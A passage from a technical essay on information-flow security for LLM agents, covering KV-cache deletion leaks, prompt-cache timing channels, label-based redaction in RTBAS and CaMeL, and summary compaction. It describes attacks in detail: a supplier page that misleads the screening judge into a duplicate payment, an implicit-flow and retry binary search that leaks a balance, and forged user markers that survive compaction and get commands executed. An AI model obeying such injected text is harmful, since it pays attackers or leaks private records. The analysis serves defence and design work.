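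Deletion even gives the contaminated entry more attention weight. *PeekKV* (2026) derives that removing a token with weight αⱼ divides every remaining weight by 1 − αⱼ and leaves the other keys unchanged. In the toy model, the full stop's weight in the second layer rises from a third to a half.

### How much influence survives in real models

Programs that send redacted text to a model as an ordinary new request do not have this problem, provided the server recomputes everything after the first change. The risk comes from systems that edit the cache to avoid that work, which can save a lot of time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, measured how long recomputation took after they deleted a short passage from a longer text. It took 17.6 times as long for a text of 32,000 tokens as for one of 1,000, because the model had to reprocess everything after the passage.

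Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, tested what happens without recomputation. They hid two facts about the same key in a long text, deleted one after the model had read everything, and asked for the values that remained. They tested each model on 96 cases, and the table shows how often it gave exactly the right answer.

| Model | Delete entries and correct positions | Recompute everything after the deletion | Rebuild the whole cache |
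|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5% | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.8% | 97.9% | 100% |

A wrong answer does not prove that the model repeated the deleted value, since editing the cache could also damage the answer in other ways. But Li and colleagues, who designed this kind of test, report that when erasure fails, the model often writes longer answers with extra values. They found that leaving the cache unedited and telling the model to ignore the passage was also unreliable.

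On ordinary questions that require several documents, the difference was much smaller. Simple deletion scored 41.7% on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 54.7% on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 43.3% and 57.0% with a rebuilt cache. These scores are weak evidence that deletion removes all trace of a passage. The deleted passages were irrelevant to the questions, so a model could keep a clear trace of one and still answer correctly. Yu and colleagues measured whether deletion harms answers, but a security test would need to check whether someone could recover the deleted text.

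A conclusion that the model drew from the removed text may survive in the cache. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, studied prompts with a rule and a changeable field, for example that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After the model had read the prompt, Li changed the status in the text and refreshed only the cache entries for that field. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decision didn't move towards the correct one at all. When Li recomputed everything after the field, the decision changed completely.

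The old conclusion was mostly stored at a few later positions, often punctuation and line breaks. Copying the entries at the eight most influential positions transferred 74% to 79% of the decision, while copying those at eight random positions transferred at most 3.5%. In the bookkeeping assistant, a line break after the ledger record might similarly hold the conclusion that no payment is due. The experiments replaced text instead of deleting it, but deletion leaves the later entries stale for the same reason. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, however, it reread the field, and refreshing the field alone was enough.

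*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also found cases where stale entries did little visible harm. Its test used 50 small groups of facts, each with an old fact, a conclusion drawn from it and a later correction. Two Qwen models gave the current answer every time, even when the old fact was masked without any recomputation, but on Llama-3.2-3B, recomputation raised accuracy by 18 percentage points.

For the two Qwen models, however, recomputation changed the margin by which the model preferred the current answer. The two caches therefore gave different probabilities, although both gave the right answer every time. Noninterference requires equal probabilities, so perfect accuracy on such a test cannot prove it.

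Stale cache entries can also let an attacker influence the output after the input is removed. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking an input after the model had read it stopped an ordinary attack every time. Inputs built to outlast removal still steered open-weight models in up to about 90% of trials, but rebuilding the cache removed the effect.

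These experiments show the leak in research software that deliberately reuses old cache entries. They do not show that a commercial service leaks redacted messages this way. An agent developer would need to find out whether the service edits its cache, or keeps the cache entries for a summary after discarding the text that was summarized.

### Repairs that work, and repairs that only look as if they do

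The reliable way to repair the cache is to recompute every token after the first removed message. In the question-answering tests by Yu and colleagues, the average time to repair the cache and answer rose from 0.38 to 0.64 seconds on Llama-3.3-70B, and from 1.17 to 2.16 seconds on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They therefore developed a faster method that recomputes only the passages that seem most relevant to the next question. With 2% of the later text recomputed, the models answered correctly in 90% to 100% of the deletion cases.

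This method does not restore confidentiality. Skipped tokens keep their old entries, and a recomputed token can attend to those entries and take in information from the deleted text again. Yu and colleagues state that their method offers no privacy guarantee and that applications with confidential data need a separate security mechanism. The method's performance also depends heavily on which tokens are recomputed. One of the other selection rules they tested scored only 1% on Llama-3.3-70B, even though it recomputed 80% of the later text.

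KVEraser has the same limitation. It trains a small add-on that replaces the deleted passage's cache entries with new ones designed to cancel the passage's effects, and leaves all later entries unchanged. It nearly matched full recomputation on the constructed test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining cache still reflects the deleted text, so they aim to match the behaviour of full recomputation rather than its cache. A supplier who asked different questions from those used in training might find a difference in behaviour.

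*Memory as a cache* (2026) instead proposes a memory design in which deleting a block of text leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded the block. In all 40 settings tested on pretrained models, deleting the block that held a planted fact lowered retrieval to the rate without the fact. The guarantee covers only that memory, and the ordinary transformer cache still needs recomputing because masking its entries does not restore the state it would have had without the text. The implementation also required a choice between a layout that reduces the computation needed for deletion and one that speeds up generation.

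With label-based redaction, a simpler option is for the server to keep one cache for each label. This works if messages keep their labels and the program only adds messages at the end. The history redacted at a given label then only grows, so the text for one payment is the beginning of the text for the next, and the server can extend the label's cache when the program next uses that label. With four labels, a conversation needs at most four caches. They take up memory, and the model processes some messages more than once, but no cache contains an entry computed from text above its label.

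### Exact matches and response time

Reusing the cache for an identical beginning doesn't carry over content from the rest of the earlier prompt. A token's entries depend only on that token and what comes before it, so if two prompts start with the same thousand tokens, those tokens have the same entries in both. Li confirmed that changing a field left every entry before it exactly the same.

The output can still differ slightly from that of a fresh run, because rounding errors depend on how the calculation is organised. The table above contains a likely example. Both recomputation columns use the same remaining text, but one reuses the beginning of the cache and the other rebuilds it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, rebuilding it gave three more correct answers out of 96. Such differences could leak information about the removed text if that text determined whether the server reused a cache, though no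 experiment here shows this happening.

Response time is a more direct concern. A server answers faster when it already holds the beginning of a prompt, so a fast answer reveals that someone has recently sent the same beginning. If customers share a cache, one customer can test guesses about another's prompts. A guess must match from the start of the prompt, which protects long or unusual text. A short record with only a few possible values has much less protection if the attacker knows everything before it.

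In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests of response times to detect caches shared across users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timings also suggested that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors, used a decoder-only transformer, which was not publicly known at the time. The audit showed that this timing channel existed in commercial services in early 2025, and it describes the disclosure of users' prompts as a potential result.

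Redaction does not close this channel, because the leak comes from other calls. The assistant may properly send the ledger record to the model while preparing a payment. The provider's cache then holds entries for that record, and a stranger who guesses the prompt can detect them, even though the redactor removed the record from every email.

A provider can prevent this between customers by giving each its own cache, but it must then recompute text that many of them use. Two employees of one company who have different permissions would still share a cache. A developer can protect a single conversation by starting its prompts with a random string, since nobody else's guess will match it, but the server can then no longer reuse the system message between conversations. Delaying every answer until a fixed time would also work, but it would lose the cache's speed advantage.

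### Other requests in the same batch

Servers usually process many requests in a batch. In principle, each request's output depends only on its own text, but this can fail in two ways.

One is rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software may change the order of addition depending on the batch size. The difference is tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model writes, and therefore the rest of the reply.

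The other applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Some implementations limit how many tokens from one batch an expert can process. When an expert is full, the server skips that expert for the extra tokens or sends them elsewhere. The text of one request can then change how the model processes another, and the effect can be much larger than a rounding difference.

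Neither effect breaks noninterference by itself. If the other requests have nothing to do with the removed text, they only add noise. The risk comes when the same agent sends a private request and a public one at about the same time. For example, if the bookkeeping assistant ran all four labels in parallel, the server might put them in one batch. The ledger record in the private run could then fill up an expert that the run writing the public email would otherwise have used. This possible leak follows from how the software works, but whether anyone could extract useful information through it depends on the service's batching rules, which customers usually cannot see.

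An operator who controls the server can put requests with different labels in separate batches, but this leaves more of the hardware idle. Removing the limit on how many tokens each expert accepts stops one request from displacing another's tokens, but the server then needs spare capacity for busy experts. Adding numbers in the same order at every batch size makes the arithmetic repeatable, usually with some loss of speed. A developer who uses a model through a commercial API can't make these changes, but can avoid sending requests with different labels at the same time.

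## What the decision to redact reveals

Separate batches and fresh caches do not help if the label depends on the removed text. The single-call argument assumed that the program fixes the label before it looks at the history. In RTBAS, a screener first reads every message, including the private and untrusted ones, and its marks determine the label.

Write s(ℓ | H) for the probability that the screener's marks lead to the label ℓ when the history is H. Write R(H, ℓ) for the history after redaction at ℓ, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model writes y after reading x. Then

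Pr(y | H) = Σ s(ℓ | H) · p(y | R(H, ℓ)),

where the sum runs over all labels ℓ.

If two histories, H and H′, look alike to an observer who sees everything whose label flows to n, their p terms are equal for every label that flows to n, by the single-call argument. This holds as long as the placeholders match, the removed text has no other route and the server computes from scratch. The observer never sees outputs with other labels, so any difference the observer can detect must come from s.

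Zhong and colleagues claim that the screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the redactor masks everything above the chosen label. This is true of direct reading. Even if the screener marked messages at random, the model could not quote the ledger in an email labelled public, because the ledger would not be in its input. But noninterference also requires the s terms to match, and the redactor does nothing to ensure that.

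Whether a message is relevant often depends on what it says, so even a screener that always marked exactly the right messages would reveal something about them.

### An email that does not arrive

Suppose the user asks the bookkeeping assistant to confirm receipt of invoice 417, and to mention the payment if the company has made one. If the ledger shows the invoice as open, the email needs only the request, so its label is (trusted, public) and the program sends it at once. If the ledger shows the invoice as paid, the email also needs the payment record, so the label becomes (trusted, private) and the program holds the email until the user approves it.

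A supplier who knows how the assistant works can take a quick confirmation as a sign that the company has not paid, and silence as a sign that it has. The confirmation contains nothing from the ledger, so no filter on its text would catch the leak.

Real screeners are less consistent. Suppose the email goes out at once in 90% of runs when the invoice is open and in 20% when it is paid. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the supplier can guess the invoice's status correctly 85% of the time from a single request.

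Asking the user doesn't close this channel. The supplier learns about the payment with the user's consent if the user approves, but if the user refuses, the supplier receives nothing, which still hints at the payment.

Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot directly observe what the agent passes to its tools. That assumption fits someone who plants text on a website, but not the recipient of an email the agent sends, who is meant to see it. Their tests for accidental leaks checked whether the agent asked for confirmation when it should have. A held email counts as a success in these tests, even if its absence reveals the secret.

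### A page that hides the evidence

The same channel lets untrusted text affect trusted actions. Suppose the user's request states the amount of invoice 417 and the supplier is a saved payee, so a payment requires no information from the supplier's web page. The ledger shows that the company has already paid the invoice. An attacker writes on the page that ledger entries for invoice 417 refer to a withdrawn duplicate and that automated systems should disregard them.

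The LM-judge reads this note along with everything else. If it accepts the note, it marks only the request, and the label is (trusted, public). The redactor then removes the page, the summary and the ledger record. The model's context still contains the instruction to pay the invoice if it is open, but no record that it has been paid, so the model may pay it again. The label flows to the payment tool's limit, so the program doesn't ask the user. The payment's label shows no untrusted influence, although the page caused the payment.

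This attacker has less power than one whose text reaches the model. The model never reads the note, so the note can't redirect the money to a new account. It can only affect which of four versions of the history the model receives. The attack also fails if the screener marks any other private message, because the redactor would then keep the ledger record as well.

The AgentDojo results do not show how often such a note would work, because those attacks are designed to make the agent misuse its tools, not to mislead the screener. RTBAS's attention classifier might be harder to mislead than the judge, since its scores moved towards injected text when the agent obeyed that text. But a note that merely makes the ledger seem unimportant may not produce the same shift.

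*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a similar weakness in SPR, a defence that defines an agent's permitted states and transitions but relies on a language model to judge whether each condition holds. The paper concludes that even carefully specified control flow remains vulnerable when the model decides whether the rules apply. Its own design uses deterministic code to classify destinations, track labels and check each release. RTBAS also uses deterministic code for redaction and tool limits, but that code enforces a label from a model that has read the attacker's text.

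### How much the choice can carry

With four labels, one call can reveal at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about the ledger to an observer who sees all public outputs. This observer can see at most three outcomes: a public output labelled trusted, a public output labelled untrusted, or no public output. Once the label is fixed, the wording of a public output depends only on public text, so it reveals nothing more about the ledger.

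The same limit applies to each later call, given what the observer has already seen, so the limits add up. Twenty calls can reveal at most 31.7 bits. A nine-digit number, such as a US social security number, contains at most 29.9 bits, so the limit doesn't rule out leaking the whole number within one long conversation.

The calculation assumes that the observer learns nothing from timing, that the number of calls does not depend on the secret, that a held call leaves no public trace, and that no tool turns private data into public data. It also assumes the observer can tell trusted outputs from untrusted ones. A supplier who sees only whether an email arrived can distinguish just two outcomes per call, which lowers the limit to 20 bits over 20 calls.

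These figures are upper limits, and ordinary use should reveal far less. A call reveals 1.58 bits only if the secret completely determines the outcome and all three outcomes are equally likely. The confirmation email, with its probabilities of 90% and 20%, reveals about 0.4 bits. An attacker who controls the web page and receives the emails could try to extract more, for example by telling the judge to choose its marks according to the next digit of an account number. Success would depend on how reliably the judge followed such instructions. A low limit is not reassuring when the secret is small, such as whether the company has paid an invoice, which is a single bit.

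RTBAS could leak much more information if it removed exactly the messages that the screener left unmarked. The secret could then affect whether each public message was present, and the model's reply might reveal which ones it had read, leaking up to one bit per message. Because the redactor uses only the label, not the individual marks, the screener has no more choices with a long history than with a short one.

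Finer labels also increase how much information can leak. Suppose each label lists which of ten outside sources influenced a message. An observer could then see a public output with any of 1,024 possible lists, or see nothing.

| How the program redacts | Outcomes per call | Ceiling per call | Fewest calls that could reveal nine digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labels | 3 | 1.58 bits | 19 |
| Labels that list ten outside sources | 1,025 | 10.0 bits | 3 |
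| Separate choice for each of 30 public messages | About 1.07 billion | 30 bits | 1 |

Finer labels reduce label creep, so a designer has to trade that benefit against a larger possible leak through the screener.

Bits are a poor measure of the danger to integrity, because the attacker with the duplicate-invoice note needs to change only one decision to make the company pay twice.

Some systems accept a narrow channel like this on purpose. Garby and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts an untrusted email into one of n fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sender can influence at most log₂ n bits and cannot insert text. In their language, programmers must mark this exception with an endorsement, a command that relabels untrusted data as trusted, so that a reviewer can find it. RTBAS's screener also turns a judgement based on untrusted text into a trusted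 label, but no command marks the exception.

### The branch that did not run

Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Garby and colleagues trace one version to a 1974 paper by Fenton and show that an attack using it works against CaMeL, whose interpreter runs code written by a model.

An attacker might inject an instruction to reveal whether a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious program, which sends an email if the balance is high, because the decision to send depends on private data. The attacker can get around this with two variables, `rich` and `tmp`.

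| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| Set `rich` and `tmp` to true | Both are public | Both are public |
| If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false | `tmp` is false and private | Skipped, so `tmp` stays true and public |
| If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false | Skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | `rich` is false and public |
| If `rich` is true, send an email | The email goes out | No email |

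CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to `rich`, so `rich` stays public even though its value depends on the balance. A system that monitors only the current run can't label the effect of a skipped command.

A standard defence is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which forbids a program from raising a public variable's label because of a decision based on private data. In the table, the rule stops the high-balance run at the second step, so no email goes out in either case. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2015) credits the rule to Zdancewic, while *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) credits Austin and Flanagan.

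The rule guarantees that if two runs differ only in private inputs and both finish, they end with the same public values. An observer may still learn one bit from whether a run finishes, and possibly more if the program produces outputs along the way.

The rule also stops harmless programs. It would end the run even if nothing later depended on `tmp`, in which case changing the label would leak nothing. Bichhawat and colleagues extend an alternative called permissive upgrade, which allows the assignment, marks the variable as partially leaked, and stops the program only if a later decision depends on that variable. In the table, the high-balance run would reach the third step before stopping.

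A label can itself be secret. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) therefore gives each variable's label its own label, which specifies who may know it. Once a computation has read private data, it may not change a label that public observers are allowed to know. The programmer can instead raise the label in advance. If the program made `tmp` private before checking the balance, the label would be the same in both runs and would reveal nothing about the balance.

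Raising labels in advance makes `tmp` private even in runs that write nothing private to it. Buiras and colleagues also describe a way to raise labels automatically whenever a program is about to read data with a more restrictive label. They acknowledge that this causes label creep, and offer a version that raises only the labels of variables the programmer has listed and blocks writes to the others.

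In RTBAS, the label ℓ changes just as the label of `tmp` does. ℓ is public for one ledger and private for another, and the supplier can see the difference. Zhong and colleagues compare ℓ to the program-counter label of earlier systems, which restricts what a program may do after a decision based on sensitive data. But a program-counter label covers all the data behind the decision, while ℓ covers only the messages that the screener selected after reading everything. Under the rule that Buiras and colleagues use, ℓ itself would have to be labeled (untrusted, private).

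Garby and colleagues apply the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations with a model. In their example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false, sends the message "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. If the program tries to send the conditional message, their interpreter stops it, because the conversation would become private when the secret is true but stay public when it is false.

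Their language also lets a program test whether a value's label flows to a given limit. The result of a test against a public limit can safely be public, because other rules in the language prevent secrets from affecting whether a value is labeled public. RTBAS runs a similar test before each tool call, but without those rules.

### Repeating a one-bit leak

CaMeL does not track its retry loop, so an attacker can repeat a one-bit leak. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the model wrote it in response to errors from earlier attempts.

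An attacker can use the loop to find a balance by binary search. The first attempt triggers a policy block if the balance is above half a billion, and each later attempt tests the midpoint of the remaining range. Thirty attempts are enough to find one value among a billion. CaMeL censors error messages to limit what passes between attempts, but Garby and colleagues note that this comes with no formal guarantee.

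*Language-Based Agent Control* concludes that retry logic must be written in the same checked language as the code it repeats. A drawback is that once a failed attempt has read untrusted data, every later attempt inherits the untrusted label, so the agent may no longer be able to make a payment.

Garby and colleagues avoid this in their agent, Randori, with a practice phase. The model writes and repairs its code against an artificial copy of the world, whose data the program can treat as trusted. Only the finished code runs on real data. But the practice phase does not raise information-flow errors, so the agent can't find and fix them before the real run.

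The loss in completed tasks seems small. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs of the AgentDojo banking tasks without attacks, and CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off. The difference is within the margin of error.

RTBAS also has a loop. When the user refuses a call, the printed algorithm continues without adding anything to the history. The model can propose the call again later, and the screener makes a new decision. Each decision can reveal a little more about the same record.

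### What a placeholder discloses

The screener's choice is one trace of the removed text, and a placeholder is another. The placeholder shows the model that something is missing and where it was, and the model's reply can reveal both.

In RTBAS, a single ◊ placeholder after the ledger lookup reveals little, because the tool would probably return a message even if it found no entry. The number of placeholders can reveal more. Suppose the assistant makes three more private lookups whenever an invoice is overdue. The model then writes a later public email from a history with four placeholders instead of one, and it might mention that the company is looking into the matter. This is a violation only if the policy treats the existence of those messages as secret.

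More informative placeholders reveal the category of the removed text. *SlotGuard* describes a tool that runs on the user's computer and replaces sensitive strings before they reach the model provider. It gives the example of a marker containing "API_KEY", which reveals that the hidden value is a key. The tool's own replacement for a file path hides the user, the company and the file name, but still shows that a sensitive PDF is in a folder called "legal".

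Placeholders can also reveal whether two hidden values are equal. *SlotGuard* computes an identifier from the value, its type and a secret key that changes with each session. The same email address gets the same identifier throughout a session, which helps the model keep track of who is who. In the bookkeeping example, if the account numbers in the ledger and on the supplier's page had different identifiers, the assistant could tell that the numbers differ. That could help it detect fraud, but it would also reveal a fact about the private ledger.

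The secret key prevents an attacker from recovering the original number by guessing. If a tool used an ordinary hash, a function that anyone can compute, an attacker who saw the identifier could hash all one billion nine-digit numbers and look for a match, which takes little time on a modern computer. Changing the key for each session also stops an attacker from directly matching identifiers between sessions.

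Plainer placeholders disclose less, but they can make the agent much less useful. *SlotGuard* reports the following success rates from a test of 200 tasks on four models.

| What the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5% to 100% |
| Generic placeholders | 2.5% |
| Placeholders that name the category | 20.5% to 38.5% |
| SlotGuard's replacements | 89.5% to 100% |

These tasks required the model to use the hidden strings, for example by passing a file path to a tool. Label-based redaction should hurt performance less, because it tries to remove whole messages that the next output does not need. SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with random strings of the same format. The new strings reveal only that format, such as the length or a standard prefix, although the surrounding text may still reveal more.

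A program that must hide even the existence of a message can omit the marker and instead include the same sentence in every prompt, saying that some messages may be missing. The prompt then doesn't show where the gaps are, so the model may repeat lookups or misread a conversation that skips a step.

### Choosing the label from permitted data

The direct remedy is to keep removed text away from the screener. Suppose the screener reads only (trusted, public) messages: the system message, the user's request, and perhaps the names of tools the assistant called based on those two. Every observer may see this text, so s(ℓ | H) is the same for any two histories that look alike. The decomposition then gives noninterference for the call if the other conditions hold.

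This works well for the payment request. The request is to pay the invoice only if it is still open, which is enough to show that the ledger matters. The screener chooses (trusted, private), the redactor removes the web page, and the model reads that the company has already paid. The attacker's note never reaches the screener or the model.

The confirmation email is harder to label because the screener cannot determine whether there is a payment to mention. A public label would prevent the email from ever mentioning one, while a private label would require the user to approve every confirmation, including those for open invoices. Tasks such as "do what the supplier's letter asks" are harder still, because nobody can tell which records they require without reading the letter.

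A screener can also work in stages, following the floating labels that Buiras and colleagues describe. It starts with (trusted, public) text and decides whether it needs more. If it asks for the trusted private messages, the label rises to (trusted, private) before it reads them. It can raise the label later, but never lower it. The final label covers everything that influenced the choice. With four labels, this takes at most two rounds of screening. However, the assistant can't look at the ledger, find it irrelevant, and then send a public email without approval.

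Running the screener in isolation does not avoid this restriction. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses a function that runs part of a program separately and returns the result in a sealed form, so the rest of the program keeps its less restrictive label. But the program has to open the result to learn which messages to redact, and opening it raises the program's label to cover everything the screener read. According to *SPA*, FIDES joins the labels of all the text its planner has received, which avoids the question but allows label creep.

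Running the model once per label, as in secure multi-execution, needs no screener but multiplies the model calls. Asking the user about every email also stops the screener from deciding which ones go out. But the user's decisions may still depend on the ledger, and Zhong and colleagues warn that constant requests tire users, who may then approve problematic calls without thinking.

A developer who keeps a screener that reads everything can at least limit how often its choice affects what outsiders see. With four labels, five such decisions reveal at most 7.9 bits, far too few to encode a nine-digit number. After the fifth decision, the program would have to use the join of the whole history, and most emails would need approval. The limit would not protect the payment status of invoice 417, which a single decision can reveal.

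## How removed text survives in summaries, memory and tools

Choosing the label from permitted text does not prevent a leak if that text already includes something the model wrote from a removed message. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant summarises the ledger record, and the redactor later removes the record but leaves the summary. Whatever the model copied or concluded from the record is still in the summary. Recomputing the server's cache doesn't remove it, because the summary is an ordinary message in the history.

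### One figure, four copies

Suppose the ledger record also says that the company will pay at most $9,200 for its next order from the supplier. While preparing for that order, the assistant writes a summary from the record, a plan from the summary, a calendar reminder from the plan, and a note for later sessions from the reminder. The table compares the correct labels with those that result if the program makes one mistake and marks the summary as public because the assistant wrote it.

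| Text | Content | Correct label | Label after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger record | Limit for next order: $9,200 | (trusted, private) | (trusted, private) |
| Summary | Invoice 417 paid, next order up to $9,200 | (trusted, private) | (trusted, public) |
| Plan | Ask for a quote, accept up to $9,200 | (trusted, private) | (trusted, public) |
| Argument of the calendar tool | Quote due Friday, limit $9,200 | (trusted, private) | (trusted, public) |
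| Stored note | This supplier's limit is $9,200 | (trusted, private) | (trusted, public) |

The next day, the user asks the assistant to request a quote, and the program chooses the label (trusted, public) for the email. With correct labels, the redactor would remove all five texts, but after the mistake it removes only the record. The model then reads the limit in the other four texts and may tell the supplier that anything under $9,200 is fine. The email tool accepts the message because the message is labeled public.

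The program made only one error, but it computed every later label from that wrong starting point. The single-call argument does not cover this case, because a different limit in the ledger would also have produced a different note, and the redactor keeps the note.

The email can reveal no more about the record than the retained context contains. If the program allowed only "paid" or "open" as the stored note and removed the other copies, the note could carry at most one bit of information about the record. A free-text note has no such useful limit.

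Untrusted text can survive in the same way. The assistant's original summary mentioned the new bank details from the supplier's web page. If the program marked that summary as trusted, the redactor would remove the page from the input for a payment but leave the attacker's account number in the summary.

### The rule that closes the route

The remedy is to give every output a label at least as restrictive as the join of everything the model read:

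label(output) ⊒ ⊔ label(m), over all messages m in the model's input.

If the model wrote a message d after reading m, then label(m) ⊑ label(d), meaning that label(m) flows to label(d). Suppose the redactor removes m because label(m) does not flow to the chosen label ℓ. If label(d) flowed to ℓ, then label(m) would too, so the redactor must also remove d. The same argument applies to anything the model wrote from d, through any number of copies.

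RTBAS follows this rule within the history, but the rule also reintroduces label creep. The original summary's statement that invoice 417 needs no further action came only from the ledger, but the redactor still removes the summary from the input for a payment because the model had also read the web page. This does little harm while the program still has the ledger record for the model to read instead. Once the summary is the only copy, neither a payment nor an email can use it without approval.

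Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) write in *GIF* that a long-running agent's later actions can depend on secrets that no longer appear in its immediate context, but that cautious labelling restricts nearly everything the agent writes afterwards.

### Erasure as a formal goal

Redaction hides a message from one model call, but the program still stores it and may include it in the next call. That is not enough when an organisation has promised to forget the information, such as a customer's card number after a payment. Computer scientists call this kind of forgetting information erasure.

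*Language-Based Information Erasure* (Chong and Myers, 2005) lets programmers attach a condition to a label. When the condition becomes true, the data must be erased or given a more restrictive label, such as one that lets only an auditor read it. *Just Forget It* (Hunt and Sands, 2008) gives the example of a card payment. The card details may go to the bank but not to other users, and the payment system must keep no record of them after the transaction.

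For a model that samples its replies, one can write the requirement with probabilities. Let m be the text to erase, u everything that users and tools supply after the erasure, and Y all outputs after it. For every alternative text m′,

Pr(Y | m, u) = Pr(Y | m′, u).

Outputs before the erasure may depend on m, since people usually supply m to influence them. The definition holds u fixed because people remember what they have read. A user who saw the $9,200 limit in an earlier reply may type it again, and no program can prevent that.

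Hunt and Sands expressed erasure as a form of noninterference in which a variable's label can change during the run. They used this to design a type system that checks a program before it runs. An agent developer can't check a language model this way, but can delete everything the model wrote after reading m. To erase the price limit, the program would have to delete the ledger record, the summary, the plan, the reminder, the note and any cache entries computed from them.

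Labels can identify these texts if they are detailed enough. Labels that list each text's sources would mark everything the ledger record may have influenced. With only four labels, the program can't tell which private texts came from this record, so it has to delete them all. Either way, it will delete some messages that the record did not affect, which is safe but may remove useful work. Copies on a mail server or in a provider's logs have to be deleted separately.

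### Laundering through tools

A label can also disappear when text passes through a tool. Zhong and colleagues describe one tool that sends messages and may handle private data, and another that reads sent messages and returns them as public. If the assistant sends the user a message containing the price limit and then reads the sent folder, the limit comes back with a public label.

RTBAS adds ℓ to the tool's own label, but this does not help if the assistant decided to open the folder based only on the user's request. The ℓ for that call is (trusted, public), so the result is labeled public too. Zhong and colleagues rely on developers to ensure that tools follow the policy internally.

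A developer could label everything from the sent folder at least as restrictively as the sending tool's limit. This would label every harmless message in the folder private. It would also miss some private messages, because users can approve calls that exceed a tool's limit. If the sending tool's limit is public and the user approves one private email, the reading tool would return that email as public.

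A more precise solution is to keep a label for each item. Most mail services have no field for a label, so the program would need its own index of message numbers and labels. It should treat any message missing from the index as (untrusted, private). Calendars, spreadsheets and shared files need the same treatment whenever one tool can write to them and another can read them.

Files need particular care because some agents save their history to them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested a method that writes the full earlier context to disk before replacing it with a summary. A tool that returned this file labeled as public would undo every redaction. The saved file did not consistently improve task performance over an ordinary summary, so developers may lose little by not saving it.

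Labels are also lost when text leaves the system. If the user approves an email that mentions the price limit, the supplier may quote the limit in a reply, which enters the history labeled (untrusted, public). The assistant could then repeat the limit to a competing supplier, although the user approved only the first disclosure.

### Automatic compaction

Long tasks make derived text unavoidable because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Agents therefore replace old messages with a summary, a process called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the program usually waits until the history passes a set length, then sends all of it to a model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.

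Compaction prompts call for the kind of detail that labels are supposed to control, such as a price limit. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. That prompt calls for constraints, user preferences and any critical data needed to continue.

With correct labels, a summary of the bookkeeping assistant's whole history would be labeled (untrusted, private), and neither an email nor a payment could use it without approval. The program could instead write one summary per label, each from the messages whose labels flow to it. The summary for public emails would contain nothing from the ledger. This takes up to four model calls, and the program must use only a version's length to decide when to compact it. If a long ledger record triggered compaction for all four, the public version's switch from full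 text to summary would reveal something about the record.

Many coding agents have no security labels, only a record of whether each message came from the user, the model or a tool, and compaction can destroy this record. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined nine open-source coding agents. Five join the history into one string before summarising it, with plain-text markers to show who wrote each part. An attacker can put a fake user marker in a web page or document, followed by a sentence granting permission. The summaries attributed the permission to the user in 87% to 100% of cases. The other four agents store the author of each message in a separate field, which text inside a message cannot change, and the attack never worked on them.

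Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack in pi, an agent that executes commands without asking the user. Pi ran the attacker's command in about half of the sessions, and never in matching sessions without the forged line. Most of the other tests used the agents' real summarising prompts but invented conversations, so the rates may differ in normal use. Telling the summariser to ignore injected text stopped only 13% to 25% of the forgeries, while comparing the summary with the user's messages caught 77%. The simpler fix is to escape the markers so that text inside a message can't imitate them.

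Separate author fields protect the summariser's input but not its output. Codex was one of the four agents that resisted the forged marker, but Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code inserted the finished summary as a user message. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Text written partly from strangers' words therefore received the user's label.

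This matters for defences that derive an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. Progent, for example, uses a model to turn that message into a list of permitted tool calls. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new list for each request and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The new list included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 episodes when the summary appeared as the user's message, but in none when the same kind of summary appeared as a tool result.

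Newer models handled injected instructions much better. When their summaries kept an attacker's account number from an injected instruction, the summaries marked it as suspicious in 219 of 220 cases. The models had more trouble with plain data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and gave a different account number, but it contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never did.

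The bookkeeping assistant's summary of the new bank details would create the same problem. The attacker only has to supply a plausible account number that the summary preserves, and does not have to give the model any instructions.

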